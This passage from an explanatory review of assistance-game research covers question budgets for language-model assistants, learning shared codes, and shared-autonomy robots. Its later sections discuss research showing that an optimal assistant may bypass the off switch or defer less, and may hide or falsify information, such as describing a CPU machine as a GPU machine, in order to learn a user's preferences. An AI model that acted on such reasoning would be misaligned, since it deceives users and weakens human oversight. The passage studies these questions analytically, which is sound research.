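| Real people | 42% | 95% |
| Model that plans for the highest reward | 97% | 100% |
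| Model that imitates the recordings | 17% | 71% |
| Model that combines imitation with planning | 44% | 91% |

The planning model was far too fast and predicted individual actions badly. The imitating model predicted them best, but its small errors accumulated and slowed it down. The combined model was close to the right speed and predicted actions almost as well as the imitating model. Such combined models also produced the best assistants.

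They then compared AssistanceZero with two assistants trained by imitation, as language models are in the early stages of their training. One learned from 10,000 simulated building sessions to predict what the person would do next, and the other also learned from recordings of an expert helper. The simulated builder needed 245 actions when working alone, about 240 with either of these assistants, and 179 with AssistanceZero. But only nine of the 18 recorded sessions included the expert, so the second assistant had little expert help to copy. They did not compare AssistanceZero with full reinforcement learning from human feedback, which is hard to apply to this game.

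Sixteen people then tried the assistants. Each built the same house five times. The first build was for practice, and the other four were done in random order: alone, with the imitating assistant, with AssistanceZero, and with a human expert. Participants did not know which assistant they had. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the imitating assistant's helpfulness at 1.7, AssistanceZero's at 3.1 and the expert's at 4.0. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone, and particularly liked how it learned from corrections. The study is small, but it shows that an assistant trained entirely with a simulated person can help real people.

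### Language models with a limited number of questions

Language models can ask any question, so their difficulty is deciding which questions are worth a user's time. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that standard training with human feedback discourages models from asking questions, because it rewards single responses that people rate highly.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues developed REVOIR, an assistant that decides by estimating the values described above. A language model writes a short list of guesses about what the user wants and weights each guess by how well it fits the conversation. It also proposes several questions and several actions. REVOIR simulates the user's answer to each question, updates the weights, and estimates how good the best action would then be. It asks only if the improvement outweighs the downside of asking.

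On a benchmark of household tasks, REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of the user's preferences. A model trained to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. REVOIR also did about six percentage points better than an assistant that always asked. Ordinary reasoning models asked for clarification less often when set to reason for longer, and they were worse at judging when a question would help. A language model simulated all the users, but REVOIR's internal model of the user differed from the simulator, so REVOIR could not predict the simulator's answers exactly.

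A simpler approach is to cap the number of questions. In *Ask Less, Ask Better*, Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026) tested eight language models on customer service and shopping tasks, where simulated users revealed their preferences only when asked. Each question counted as 1 unit of the user's attention, plus up to 1 if it was hard to read and up to 1 if it was avoidable, for example because the user had already answered it. Another language model scored both additions. Human judges also compared conversations that had the same number of questions. When they saw a difference in effort, they agreed with this measure 75% of the time about which conversation took more.

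Without a limit, the models asked 2.84 questions per task. Limits of one to three questions cut the attention cost by 36–73% and kept 86–94% of the reward. The table gives averages on scales from 0 to 100, and the research tasks come from a separate test in which the user held back clues that the model needed for a search:

| Rule for asking | Customer service: reward | Customer service: attention cost | Research: reward | Research: attention cost |
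|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 49.4 | 29.5 | 32.7 | 19.0 |
| Instruction to ask sparingly | 47.0 | 24.9 | 31.7 | 15.8 |
| Ask if the information gain is high enough | 47.4 | 30.7 | 32.3 | 18.4 |
| Fixed limit | 44.7 | 13.7 | 29.6 | 16.0 |
| Fixed limit, with review of each question | 43.9 | 12.0 | 28.7 | 15.1 |

In customer service, the fixed limit lowered reward by 4.7 points and saved 15.8 points of attention, so it is a good choice for users who value a point of attention at more than about 0.3 points of reward. It was a bad choice in the research tasks, because telling the models to ask sparingly gave a higher reward and took slightly less attention. The rule based on information gain took more of users' attention in customer service than having no rule, and it also lowered the reward.

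The review in the last row checks each proposed question against a record of what the user has already said and what the model has found out. It can approve the question, replace it or block it. The questions left after review were more useful on average, but each extra point of attention saved lowered the reward by almost half a point. Without the record, reviewing the questions made the results worse because the reviewer couldn't see earlier answers.

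Zhang and colleagues also found that how often a model asked did not predict how much it gained from asking. GPT-6 Astra and Grok 4.6 gained more than twice as much reward per unit of attention as any of the other six models.

*CONTRA* (2026) applies a similar filter to programming requests. It generates many possible questions and keeps those whose answers would change how the program behaves, which rules out questions like the one about odd-numbered wishes. It then chooses among the remaining questions or stops.

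The best number of questions also depends on the model. In *Clarify-Then-Search* (2026), models could ask one, two or three questions before a long search. All did better with two questions than with one, but only some improved further with a third. The models' ranking changed with the limit, because choosing one good question is a different skill from choosing a good series. A developer should compare models at the limit users will face.

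## Learning a shared code through repeated use

The lunch example has two perfect codes, and the person and the kitchen may each settle on a different one. The value of each combination is:

| | Kitchen serves rice on left, pasta on right | Kitchen serves pasta on left, rice on right |
|---|---|---|
| She presses left for wishes 1 to 3, right for 4 to 6 | 1 | 0 |
| She presses left for wishes 4 to 6, right for 1 to 3 | 0 | 1 |

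Every lunch is right if their codes match and wrong if the codes are crossed, because rice and pasta never satisfy the same wish. If each player picks a code by tossing a coin, the average is 1/2, so they would do better with soup every day, which gives 2/3.

More messages make this worse. Suppose ten equally likely preferences each need a different action, and the person has ten buttons. About 3.6 million different codes would then work perfectly. If the person and the assistant choose their codes independently, the assistant takes the right action for only one preference in ten on average, which is no better than guessing without any buttons.

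A person with two unlabelled switches can't simply agree on a code with the kitchen, as two people in the same room would, so she and the kitchen have to learn one from how the lunches turn out.

### Why one player should hold still

Suppose they start with crossed codes and both notice that lunch was wrong. If both change, the codes are still crossed the next day, and this can go on forever. If neither changes, nothing improves either. If only the kitchen changes, the second lunch is right. (Tossing new coins after each failure also works eventually, but from crossed codes it takes two wrong lunches on average instead of one.)

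Starting from switches that mean nothing is harder. While she presses at random, a kitchen that learns from results will end up serving soup whichever switch she presses, which is the babbling equilibrium described earlier. To get out of it, she has to start using a code before it benefits her.

Suppose she always presses left for wishes 1 to 3 and right for wishes 4 to 6. The kitchen keeps serving the same dish for a switch until that dish fails, then picks one of the other two at random. On the left switch, soup fails for wish 1, pasta always fails and rice never does, so the kitchen ends up serving rice. This takes two wrong lunches per switch on average, or four in all.

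The kitchen's rule works because she never sends back the right dish. If she sometimes sends back a good bowl of rice, the kitchen will drop rice again, so it needs a method that averages over many lunches.

### Regret in the repeated game

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues study what two players can achieve over $T$ rounds in games of any size. Nature fixes each round's preference before play begins. The sequence can follow any pattern, so the players need no prior. Each round follows the steps of the single game, and both players see the reward.

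The person learns more from each round than the assistant does, because she knows her preference and can work out what reward every other message and action would have earned. The assistant learns only the reward for the action it took. If she rejects the soup, for example, the assistant can't tell which of the other dishes she wanted. It still gets more feedback than the robot in the assistive bandit of Chan and colleagues, which never saw a reward.

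The measure of success is assistance regret, which compares the players with the best fixed code in hindsight:

$$R_T^{\alpha} = \alpha \max_{\pi_H,\,\pi_A} \sum_{t=1}^{T} r\big(\pi_H, \pi_A; \theta^{(t)}\big) \;-\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} r\big(\pi_H^{(t)}, \pi_A^{(t)}; \theta^{(t)}\big).$$

Here $r(\pi_H, \pi_A; \theta)$ is the reward the two policies earn under preference $\theta$, and the superscript $(t)$ marks the preference and policies of round $t$. The players aim for a fraction $\alpha$ of the best code's reward. If a perfect code is available and the players get 900 of 1,000 lunches right, the regret at $\alpha = 1$ is 100. Learning succeeds in this sense if regret grows more slowly than $T$, because the average regret per round then shrinks towards zero.

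Ananthakrishnan and colleagues set $\alpha$ to $1 - 1/e$, about 0.632, because no fast method can guarantee a larger fraction of the best code's value in general. In the lunch game, the target is 632 right lunches in 1,000. Serving soup every day already gives about 667 if the wishes are equally common, so two players who never learned to use the switches would meet the target. The guarantee is more useful in games like the one with ten buttons, where no single action does well.

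### A plan that seldom changes

In each round of the algorithm, the person uses all the preferences so far to plan compatible policies for herself and the assistant, then follows her own. The assistant can't see the plan and has to learn its policy from the rewards.

Adding and subtracting what the plan would have earned splits the regret in two:

$$R_T^{\alpha} = \big(\alpha \cdot \text{best code} - \text{plan}\big) + \big(\text{plan} - \text{actual play}\big).$$

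The first bracket is the plan's regret. The second is what the players lose because the assistant has not yet learned its half. While the plan stays the same, each message has a fixed right answer that the assistant can learn, but some of that learning is lost whenever the plan changes. The second bracket is therefore at most the assistant's tracking regret, which is its loss compared with an assistant that knows the best policy for each stretch between changes.

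The person can compute her plan without trial and error, so she is the natural one to lead. She should change the plan rarely, even when a slightly better one is available, because each change sets back the assistant's learning. The assistant should adapt quickly.

The assistant runs a separate learner for each message. In the kitchen, one learner picks the dish for the left switch and another picks the dish for the right, and each updates only when she presses its switch. The learners can use Fixed-Share, a standard method that always keeps a little probability on every dish so it can adapt quickly when one that used to fail becomes the right one.

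Keeping the person's plan steady takes more work. Her algorithm uses the method of weights and random draws described earlier, so the plan can change because the weights move or because the draw comes out differently. To keep the weights steady, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues use an optimiser that only occasionally jumps to a new point. Even with constant weights, drawing a dish for each switch afresh every day would often change the plan. If both switches had half their weight on rice and half on pasta, the plan would change on three days out of four on average. The algorithm therefore draws its random numbers once, at the start, and reuses them.

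When the players reuse a single random draw, they also keep its result, good or bad. If the draw gives both switches the same dish, both keep that dish until the weights change. The guarantee covers only the average over possible draws.

### How fast the regret grows

Ignoring logarithmic factors and the size of the game, the plan changes about $\sqrt T$ times over $T$ rounds. An assistant that has to track $p$ stretches between changes has a regret of about $\sqrt{Tp}$, which is $T^{3/4}$ when $p = \sqrt T$. The plan's own regret is only about $T^{1/2}$, so the total regret grows as $T^{3/4}$. The average regret per round therefore falls as $T^{-1/4}$, and halving it takes 16 times as many rounds.

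The full bound also includes the numbers of messages and actions and a logarithm. For 1,000 lunches with two switches and three dishes, and with the unstated constants set to 1, the bound is about 7,900, which is more than the number of lunches. It drops below the 63% target only after about a billion lunches. The theorem describes how learning scales, and a designer can't use it to predict how long a particular user will need.

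### Announcing a new policy

Relearning after each change causes most of this regret. The assistant could avoid it if the person told it the new policy, but she can communicate only through the switches. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues solve this by having the players agree before the game on a random string of presses that means "a new policy follows" and a list that gives every assistant policy its own short string.

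With two switches, three dishes and 1,000 rounds, the signal is $\lceil 2\log_2 1000 \rceil = 20$ presses long. Three presses can distinguish only eight of the kitchen's nine possible policies, so she needs four to specify the new one. The kitchen continually checks the last 20 presses. When they match the signal, it interprets the next four as a policy and starts using it.

The signal has to be long so that she doesn't send it by accident while ordering lunch. Any given run of 20 ordinary presses has about a one-in-a-million chance of matching it. There are at most 1,000 such runs, so the chance of a false alarm in the whole game is below one in 1,000.

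During the 24 rounds of an announcement, her presses don't depend on what she wants, and in the worst case every lunch is wrong. Suppose the players are using soup and rice, which gets 5/6 of lunches right, and she announces rice and pasta, which gets all of them right. The announcement loses up to 20 lunches that the old code would have got right, and the new code needs 120 rounds to make up for a loss of 20. A game of 1,000 rounds has room for only 41 announcements, even if the players do nothing else.

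In the long run the method does better, because regret now grows as $T^{1/2}$, again ignoring logarithmic factors. Halving the average regret per round takes four times as many rounds instead of 16 times as many. In both cases, regret is measured against $1-1/e$ times the performance of the best code.

The two players could agree in advance that left means rice, but they don't yet know which policy will suit the preferences to come. So they agree on names for all nine policies and choose among them later. It is an open question whether players can reach the faster rate without any prior agreement.

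Ananthakrishnan and colleagues call the $T^{1/2}$ rate optimal up to logarithms, but their proof doesn't quite establish this for their own target, which is 63% of the best code's value. The proof uses a game with one message and two almost equally common preferences, in which the assistant has to guess the preference. No assistant can quickly tell which preference is slightly more common, so regret against the best code's full value grows at least as $T^{1/2}$. But any assistant in this game is right about half the time, and the best code is right only slightly more often, so no assistant has any regret against 63% of the best code's value.

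### Preferences that respond to past play

The guarantees hold only if nature fixes the preferences in advance. If nature can choose each preference after seeing the players' past behavior, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that regret can grow in proportion to $T$ whatever the players do.

A smaller kitchen has three wishes, three dishes that each satisfy one wish, and two switches. The best code in hindsight leaves out the rarest wish, so it gets at least 2/3 of the lunches right. If Nature knows how both players choose, but not how their random choices will fall in the current round, it can always find a wish that the kitchen gets right at most half the time.

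To see why, suppose the kitchen has a better than even chance with both wish 1 and wish 2. Then it must answer one switch with dish 1 more than half the time, and the other with dish 2 more than half the time. Whichever switch she presses for wish 3, the kitchen brings dish 3 less than half the time, so nature gives her wish 3. The players get at most 1/2 of a lunch per round, while a fixed code would have gotten them 2/3, so they lose at least 1/6 of a lunch per round forever.

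With ten messages, the loss is at least 0.41 per round. In these games, the players' regret against 63% of the best code also grows in proportion to $T$ with four or more messages.

People don't choose their preferences to make the kitchen fail, but those preferences can still depend on earlier rounds. Someone might tire of rice after eating it for a week, for example. The guarantees don't cover her either, although she may be quite easy to serve.

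### What this leaves unproved about real users

In these theorems, the person also runs an algorithm. She remembers every preference she has had, updates a weight for every pair of message and action, and samples from a complicated probability distribution. People don't decide which switch to press this way. The assistant's side is more realistic, because in the version without announcements it needs to know only the messages it receives, its own possible actions and the rewards.

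If the user follows some other rule, part of the guarantee still holds. An assistant with low tracking regret will do nearly as well as the best responses to her rule, as long as she seldom changes it and doesn't choose her presses in reaction to what the assistant does. But her rule may be a poor one. If she presses by odd and even, the best response is soup, so the assistant will learn to serve soup. The paper contains no experiments, and its theorems do not show that real users find good codes or keep them long enough for the assistant to learn them.

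### Robots that teach their own code

Assistive robots usually reverse these roles, with the person adapting to the robot's fixed code. In *Communicating Robot Conventions through Shared Autonomy*, Jonnavittula and Losey (2022) study shared autonomy, which blends a person's commands with a robot's own movements. A person steers a robot arm with a joystick while the robot works out what they are reaching for and helps. Jonnavittula and Losey treat this as an assistance game with many equally good solutions and call the robot's choice among them its convention.

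Suppose a user wants a notepad that lies next to a marker. Most people point the joystick straight at the notepad, which leaves the robot unsure which object they want. Many robots assume that people aim roughly at their target, and users can make their choice clearer to such a robot by exaggerating and aiming to the side of the notepad away from the marker. New users have to learn this by trial and error.

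Jonnavittula and Losey instead have the robot demonstrate better inputs while it helps. The robot first works out the most likely task, $\theta^*$. From state $s$ it then makes the movement that would have been the clearest sign of $\theta^*$ if the person had made it with the joystick:

$$a_R = \arg\max_a \frac{\pi_H(a \mid s, \theta^*)}{\sum_{\theta} \pi_H(a \mid s, \theta)} \quad \text{subject to} \quad V_{\theta^*}(s) - Q_{\theta^*}(s, a) \le \varepsilon.$$

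$V_{\theta^*}(s)$ is the reward for completing the task as well as possible, and $Q_{\theta^*}(s,a)$ is the reward for making movement $a$ first. The constraint therefore limits how much reward the robot may give up to teach. A kitchen could do something similar by lighting up the left switch whenever it serves rice.

They also give a theoretical argument for teaching. If a person has to discover the right inputs alone, the number of mistakes she makes grows at least logarithmically with the number of interactions, but if she copies the robot, it stays bounded. The logarithmic growth applies only if the results of her inputs are noisy. If the right direction always works, she can try each direction once and then stop making mistakes. The bound assumes that people copy the robot, and only an experiment can show whether they do.

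They divided 27 participants into three groups. One group used a standard robot that gave no hints. A second used the same robot with written descriptions of its convention, such as "left and down" for the notepad, and a third used the robot that demonstrated. Participants reached for a soup can or a notepad in three layouts, with the objects closer together each time. An attempt counted as a success if the participant completed the right task with fewer joystick inputs than the average across all participants.

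The demonstrating robot had a significantly higher success rate than the standard robot in all three layouts, and a higher one than the written descriptions in the second and third. It also did better than both when Jonnavittula and Losey introduced a deliberately strange convention, in which small left-and-right movements meant "open the drawer" and large ones meant "fetch the soup can". The measure depends on what the other participants did, so it shows which robot was easier to learn but not how much effort a user would save.

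Eight of the nine people in the demonstration group picked up the convention within one or two interactions. The ninth never did, and when the robot moved in an unexpected direction, pushed the opposite way to cancel the movement. What people learned didn't carry over to a new layout, where the robot's confidence in the right task rose by only 2 to 4% in every group. The robot gave no help in that part of the study, so participants may have seen no reason to exaggerate.

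### Showing the person how the robot has read her

A robot can also display its current guess. Hoegerman, Sagheb and colleagues, in *Aligning Learning with Communication in Shared Autonomy*, tested how this changes what people do. In an online study, 25 people watched an animated robot arm start to move and chose whether to steer it or let it carry on. They were more likely to let it carry on when they could see the probability it gave to each goal. Ten people then steered a real arm with a gamepad and gave fewer inputs when they could see the probabilities.

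With a display, doing nothing becomes a message. A person who sees that the robot has guessed correctly can let go, so one who keeps pushing is probably objecting. Hoegerman and colleagues changed the robot's model of the user accordingly. The robot assumes that people prefer movements with a low value of

$$Q(s, a, \theta) = \text{change in distance to } \theta \;+\; b(\theta)\,\lVert a \rVert,$$

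where $\lVert a \rVert$ is the size of the push and $b(\theta)$ is the displayed probability of goal $\theta$. In the older model, effort counts equally for every goal. In the new one, it counts for more when the robot already seems to know the goal.

For example, suppose the display shows 80% for a fork and 20% for a spoon right beside it, and the person pushes one unit towards both. Under the old model, the push is equally good evidence for either, so the probabilities stay the same. Under the new model, someone who wanted the fork would have had little reason to push, so the fork's probability drops to 69% (with $\beta = 1$). If the person lets go, the robot gradually takes more control.

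Twelve people tested the system on three kitchen tasks, such as fetching a salt shaker and putting it back. Each person used the older robot without a display, the older robot with a display, and the robot with both the display and the new model. People needed significantly fewer inputs with the third version in all three tasks, and they rated it highest for control, assistance, prediction and adaptation. Testing the older robot with a display was a good choice because it separates the benefit of the new model from the benefit of seeing the robot's guess.

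### An interface that learns its signals from scratch

In both studies, the robot started with a code, whereas *LIMIT* (Christie and Losey, 2023) lets one develop during use. Unlike in the lunch example, the machine has the private information and the person acts on it. In the paper's main example, the interface has the location of a lost phone but can only switch lights on and off, while the person walks around looking for the phone. The interface isn't given the person's goal, and the lights have no agreed meaning at first.

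LIMIT tries to make the person's actions depend as much as possible on the hidden information. The ideal measure of this is the mutual information

$$I(a; \theta \mid s) = H(a \mid s) - H(a \mid s, \theta),$$

where $H$ is uncertainty in bits, $\theta$ is the location of the phone, and $a$ is what the person does in state $s$. It is high if people do many different things overall but always do the same thing for the same location. Since this is too hard to compute directly, LIMIT trains three neural networks as a substitute. One predicts how the person will respond to a signal, one chooses the signals, and one tries to recover the hidden location from the predicted movements. The signals are good if the predictions match what the person really does and the third network can tell the locations apart.

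Mutual information is the same for a matched code and a crossed one. In Christie and Losey's example, an interface shows blue when the phone is on the right and red when it is on the left, but the person goes left for blue and right for red. Her movements depend perfectly on the phone's location, and they always take her away from it. Similarly, a crossed lunch code transmits a full bit, but nobody gets the lunch they want. LIMIT relies on the person to fix this, since she finds out where the phone was and can reverse her reading of the colours. The interface gives her recent behaviour much more weight than her old behaviour so that it can adapt when she changes.

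Christie and Losey first tested pretrained signals in an online study with 37 participants. In each round, participants saw two coloured bars, guessed where the phone was, and then saw the answer. Their guesses were closer with LIMIT's signals than with a random mapping, and they found LIMIT easier to understand. The signals didn't change during the study, so only the participants could have learned.

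In a second study, the interface kept learning while 11 people used it in person. They searched a room with the help of lights, moved a robot arm to the right place by following the pitch of a note, and adjusted another movement by feeling air bags inflate around the arm. The comparison was a method that searches for signals that lead to high rewards, and unlike LIMIT it could see the rewards:

| Task | Final error | Distance moved | Time |
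|---|---|---|---|
| Lights | Lower with LIMIT | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Sounds | No significant difference | Shorter with LIMIT | Shorter with LIMIT |
| Air bags | No significant difference | Shorter with LIMIT | Shorter with LIMIT |

Participants also rated LIMIT's signals as more consistent and easier to understand. The differences appeared within five to ten interactions, though Christie and Losey acknowledge that they are smaller than one might expect. This is far faster than the general theory guarantees, partly because simulated users had already trained both methods.

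Other systems learn to interpret a person's inputs. Christie and Losey mention one that learns which drone movement each key press should cause, and another that learns how joystick directions should map to movements of an assistive arm.

The studies of robot conventions, displayed guesses and LIMIT all come from the same laboratory at Virginia Tech. Between 9 and 12 people tested each method in person. The researchers recruited them from the university community, not specifically from people who depend on such devices. None of the studies used gaze or brain signals, which are usually much noisier than a joystick, so people who communicate through those signals may need longer to learn a code.

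### How a newcomer can learn a code

Copying worked in the joystick study because the robot already had a code. A newcomer can also work out a code by watching others use it, even without knowing what they are talking about. *Decoding Communications with Partial Information* (Cope and McBurney, 2025) compares this to an infant listening to adults and shows how it can work in a small grid.

In their example, a speaker sees a goal on a four-by-four grid and sends a message to a listener, who walks there. An observer sees the message and the steps but neither the goal nor the starting point. Suppose the message is 0011 and the listener goes right, right and up. A sensible listener doesn't walk into walls or away from the goal, so the walk must have started in the two left-hand columns and the bottom three rows. The goal must be in the two right-hand columns and the top three rows, which leaves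 six of the 16 squares.

If the observer later sees 0011 followed by left, up and up, the goal must be in the first three columns and the top two rows. Only two squares fit both walks. After a few more walks, the observer could usually work out what the message means.

This inference assumes that the observer knows what kind of thing the messages stand for. Cope and McBurney contrast a speaker who names the goal square with one who says only which way to go. Both may guide the listener perfectly, but an observer who mistakes "go up" for the name of a square will look for one square that fits every walk and may find none. The observer can avoid this mistake by considering every sensible way of playing the game, but that can take too much computation. Considering only a few is faster but may leave out the one the players are using. Cope and McBurney also train a neural network to decode the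 messages and describe its first results in the grid as encouraging.

The observer in this example learns a code that already works, which doesn't explain how two players arrive at one. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues note that earlier work in game theory and evolutionary biology mostly treats the emergence of a language as a search for an equilibrium. The players may end up in a poor equilibrium, and that work usually doesn't analyse how long they take to reach one. Watching others doesn't help if they are stuck in a poor equilibrium. For example, a new cook who watches a kitchen serve soup after every press will learn to do the same.

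## When the assistant also knows things the person does not

In nearly every game so far, only the assistant has had something to learn. But assistants often have information that the person lacks. For example, an assistant that has just read a log file may know that an installation failed, while the person who asked for it does not. She can still stop the assistant, but she may stop it at the wrong moments, which makes it harder to say when the assistant should leave a decision to her.

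### The off switch as a one-bit channel

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced the off-switch game in 2017. An assistant is considering a single action, such as sending an email for a person. It can act at once, switch itself off, or defer to the person, who then either allows the action or switches the assistant off. Her channel carries one bit, which is enough to choose between those two outcomes.

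Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, and the person knows which. Acting at once is worth 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the assistant defers, she allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad, for an average of 6. Her one bit therefore adds 4 over acting at once.

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) points out several assumptions behind this result, including that she always decides correctly. If she makes the wrong decision with probability $e$, deferring is worth $6 - 10e$, so it is still the best choice when $e$ is below 0.4. This limit falls as the assistant becomes more confident that the action is good. If it is 99% sure, it should defer only if she makes mistakes less than 1% of the time.

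Getting her answer must not reduce the reward either. In the example, deferring stops being worthwhile once getting an answer reduces the reward by more than 4. The two players must also have the same reward. An assistant that added a private bonus of 15 for finishing the job would value even the harmful action at +5, so it would never want her to stop it. The game has only one round.

The last assumption is that the person knows everything the assistant knows. This is doubtful for a capable assistant with access to more data than she has. Garber and colleagues study what happens without this assumption.

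### When each player sees only part of the situation

In the partially observable off-switch game, chance draws a state $s$, and each player receives an observation that depends on it. The person's preferences are part of what she observes. The assistant then acts, switches itself off, or defers to the person, who decides whether the action goes ahead. Both players receive $u_a(s)$ if it does and $u_o(s)$ if it does not.

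For example, a person wants to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or version 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. The assistant has a piece of code for the job, and only the assistant knows whether it is legacy code, written for version 1.0, or modern code, written for version 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely. Not running the code is worth 0, and running it is worth:

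| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 (nothing happens) | +5 |

If the assistant always defers, the person can't tell which code it has. She refuses on version 1.0, where the average payoff is −1, and agrees on version 2.0, where it is +2. The value of always deferring is $(-1+5)/4 = 1$.

The person and the assistant can do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and defers only when the code is modern. The person keeps the same rule, which now gives the right decision whenever the assistant asks. The value is $(3-1+5)/4 = 1.75$, and no other pair of policies does as well. So the best assistant sometimes bypasses the off switch, even though it shares her reward and she never makes a mistake given what she knows.

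Deferring now works as a message, because the assistant asks the person only about modern code. When it asks, she can infer that the code is modern. If it asked every time, she couldn't infer from the question which code it had.

If the assistant knows nothing relevant beyond what the person knows, always deferring to her is optimal, even if she doesn't know the full state. If she knows nothing relevant beyond what the assistant knows, it never needs to defer. But Garber and colleagues show that giving her more information doesn't always move the assistant towards deferring.

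In a variant of the file game, there are three equally likely versions, 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0. Running type A code on them is worth +1, −2 and +3 respectively, and running type B code is worth −5, +3 and +3. If the person sees only the first digit of the version number, she should refuse on version 1 and agree on version 2. The assistant should then always defer to her, which gives an expected value of 1.

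If she sees the whole number, she can agree on version 1.1 as well, which is right for type B code and wrong for type A. This makes her more useful for type B, so the assistant should now defer to her only for that type and run type A code without asking, which gives a value of 1.33. Always deferring would give only 1.17.

### More messages can mean less deference

Garber and colleagues then let each player send one message, without penalty, from their own fixed set before the assistant acts. They call the two sets together a message system.

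Adding messages never lowers the best attainable value, because the players can ignore the new messages and use any pair of policies from the smaller system. In the two-version file game, the assistant needs only one bit to say which code it has. This raises the value from 1.75 to 2, the maximum possible, and the assistant can defer every time. One bit from the person, naming her version, also raises the value to 2, but then the assistant never needs to defer, so the value alone doesn't determine how often the assistant defers.

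When the assistant has too few messages to report everything it sees, an extra one can make it defer less. Garber and colleagues prove this with a table of payoffs that also fits a small restaurant. The kitchen assistant knows which dish is ready, and the host knows which guest is waiting. The assistant can serve the dish, throw it away, or ask the host whether to serve it. The four kinds of guest are equally likely. Suppose each curry is ready on 10% of days and rice on the other 80%. Each entry is the payoff from serving the dish, multiplied by the probability that it is the one ready:

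| Guest | Peanut curry | Prawn curry | Rice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allergic to prawns | 5 | −10 | −1 |
| Allergic to peanuts | −10 | 5 | −1 |
| Allergic to both | −10 | −10 | 1.5 |
| No allergies | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Adding up the entries for the dishes that reach guests and dividing by four gives the value of a code.

Suppose first that the assistant can ask "Shall I serve it?" but can't say what the dish is. It should ask every day. The host agrees only for guests with no allergies, which gives a value of $30/4 = 7.5$. Serving rice without asking would lower the value to 7.375.

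When the assistant has two messages, "peanut" and "prawn", the best code uses them for the curries, and the host gives the right answer each time. The assistant serves rice without asking. The value is $(15+15+9.5)/4 = 9.875$, but the assistant now defers on only 20% of days. If it still asked every day, one message would have to cover both rice and a curry, and the value would be at most 9.75.

With a third message, "rice", the assistant can again ask every day, and the value rises to 10.375. Deference has fallen from 100% to 20% and then returned to 100%, while the value has risen at each step. With two messages, the assistant uses both for the dishes where a mistake is most harmful and makes the less important decision itself.

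(The original table has 1 where this one has 1.5. Always asking is then also worth 9.75 with two messages, exactly as much as serving rice unasked. The proof overlooks this tie, because it doesn't consider codes in which two dishes share a message. The change to 1.5 breaks the tie and makes the claim true.)

These results assume that the person takes into account when the assistant chooses to ask. Garber and colleagues also consider a person who ignores this and judges the action only by her own observation. More information can then lower the value. Suppose there are three equally likely kinds of day and two equally likely jobs, A and B. On the first kind of day, either job is worth +1. On the second, A is worth +2 and B is worth −3. On the third, both are worth −4.

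If she can tell all three kinds apart, she allows a job only on the first, because the second kind averages −0.5. This gives a value of 1/3. If she can recognise only the third kind, she allows jobs on the other two, which together average +0.25. The assistant can then ask about A and switch itself off for B, which raises the value to 1/2. So an assistant that wanted the best outcome for her would prefer that she knew less.

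### Hiding things in order to learn

Emmons, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, study when an assistant has a reason to control what the person sees. In their game, both players can act over many steps, and each receives private observations along the way. An action by the assistant interferes with the person's observations if another action would have had the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward, but would have told her more. An action tells her more if she could use the observation it gives her to reproduce the other one, perhaps with some added randomness, but not the reverse.

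Because the assistant has the same reward as the person, it often has a reason to be open with her. In one example, the assistant tries to install some software, which works half the time, and she then decides whether to run an experiment. Running it is worth +1 if the installation succeeded and −2 if it failed. Without a log, running the experiment is worth −0.5 on average, so she should not run it and gets 0. If the assistant turns logging on, she can run the experiment only after a success, which raises her average reward to 0.5. Emmons and colleagues contrast this with reinforcement learning from human feedback, where an assistant may earn better ratings by hiding an error.

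The assistant may still have reason to hide things if it knows something she doesn't and can't tell her. Suppose she asks for a list of software versions to install, and only the assistant knows which ones are compatible with her system. It removes the incompatible ones, so she installs a version that works. Each deletion, considered alone, removes information. But if she knows the assistant's rule, she can learn from the shorter list which versions are compatible, which she couldn't learn from the full list. Emmons and colleagues prove that some optimal code never interferes when interference is judged by the assistant's whole policy rather than its individual actions. If the assistant's channel is large enough to report everything it sees, it doesn't need the individual deletions either.

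The assistant may also hide facts from a person to learn what she prefers. Suppose she chooses one of two computers for a job today, and the assistant will choose one for a more important job later. She cares a lot about whether a computer is built around graphics processors (GPUs) or ordinary ones (CPUs), and a little about the manufacturer. The assistant knows none of this. Both of today's computers are built around CPUs, but they come from different manufacturers, so her choice will reveal only which manufacturer she prefers. If the assistant instead falsely describes one of them as a GPU machine, her choice will show which type she wants.

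In this example, the right manufacturer is worth 1 today, and the right type is worth 10 later. If each preference is equally likely to go either way, the average rewards are:

| What the players do | Today | Later | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The descriptions are true, and she picks her favourite | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| The assistant disguises one machine, and she picks her favourite | 0.5 | 10 | 10.5 |
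| The descriptions are true, and by agreement she picks the first machine if she prefers GPUs | 0.5 | 10 | 10.5 |
| The descriptions are true, and she can also state which type she prefers | 1 | 10 | 11 |

The third row shows that the disguise is not strictly necessary, but the alternative is a strange code in which she picks a machine for a reason unrelated to the machine, which Emmons and colleagues consider implausible. In the last row she no longer has to use her choice as a message, so she can pick what she likes today and the assistant gains nothing from the disguise. Emmons and colleagues prove the general result for channels in both directions that can carry everything each player knows. The channel from the assistant removes the other motive, the one in the software example.

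They also answer the objection that the assistant could ask. They argue that asking before every decision would be a burden if there are many. But the example requires only one bit of information, and a general statement such as "I prefer GPUs" would also cover later jobs, like the descriptions in Sumers and colleagues' mushroom experiment. The motive to hide information is therefore strongest for devices that don't let the person make such a statement.

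Emmons and colleagues use the term "interference" instead of "deception" because a person who knows the assistant's policy can still form accurate beliefs about the world. Real users would find it hard to meet that condition. Someone who doesn't know that the assistant sometimes changes descriptions will believe she is using a GPU machine when she isn't.

### Hiding things from a person who makes mistakes

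The assistant can have a third motive even when neither player has private information to convey. Suppose a person has to run a command with one of two options. The right option is worth either 7 or 1, with equal probability, and the wrong one is worth 0. The assistant can show her the full manual, which identifies the right option and gives its value, or a short summary, which only identifies the right option. With the summary, she expects the right option to be worth 4.

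If she chooses by the logistic rule with $\beta = 1$, her chance of a mistake depends on how much she thinks is at stake:

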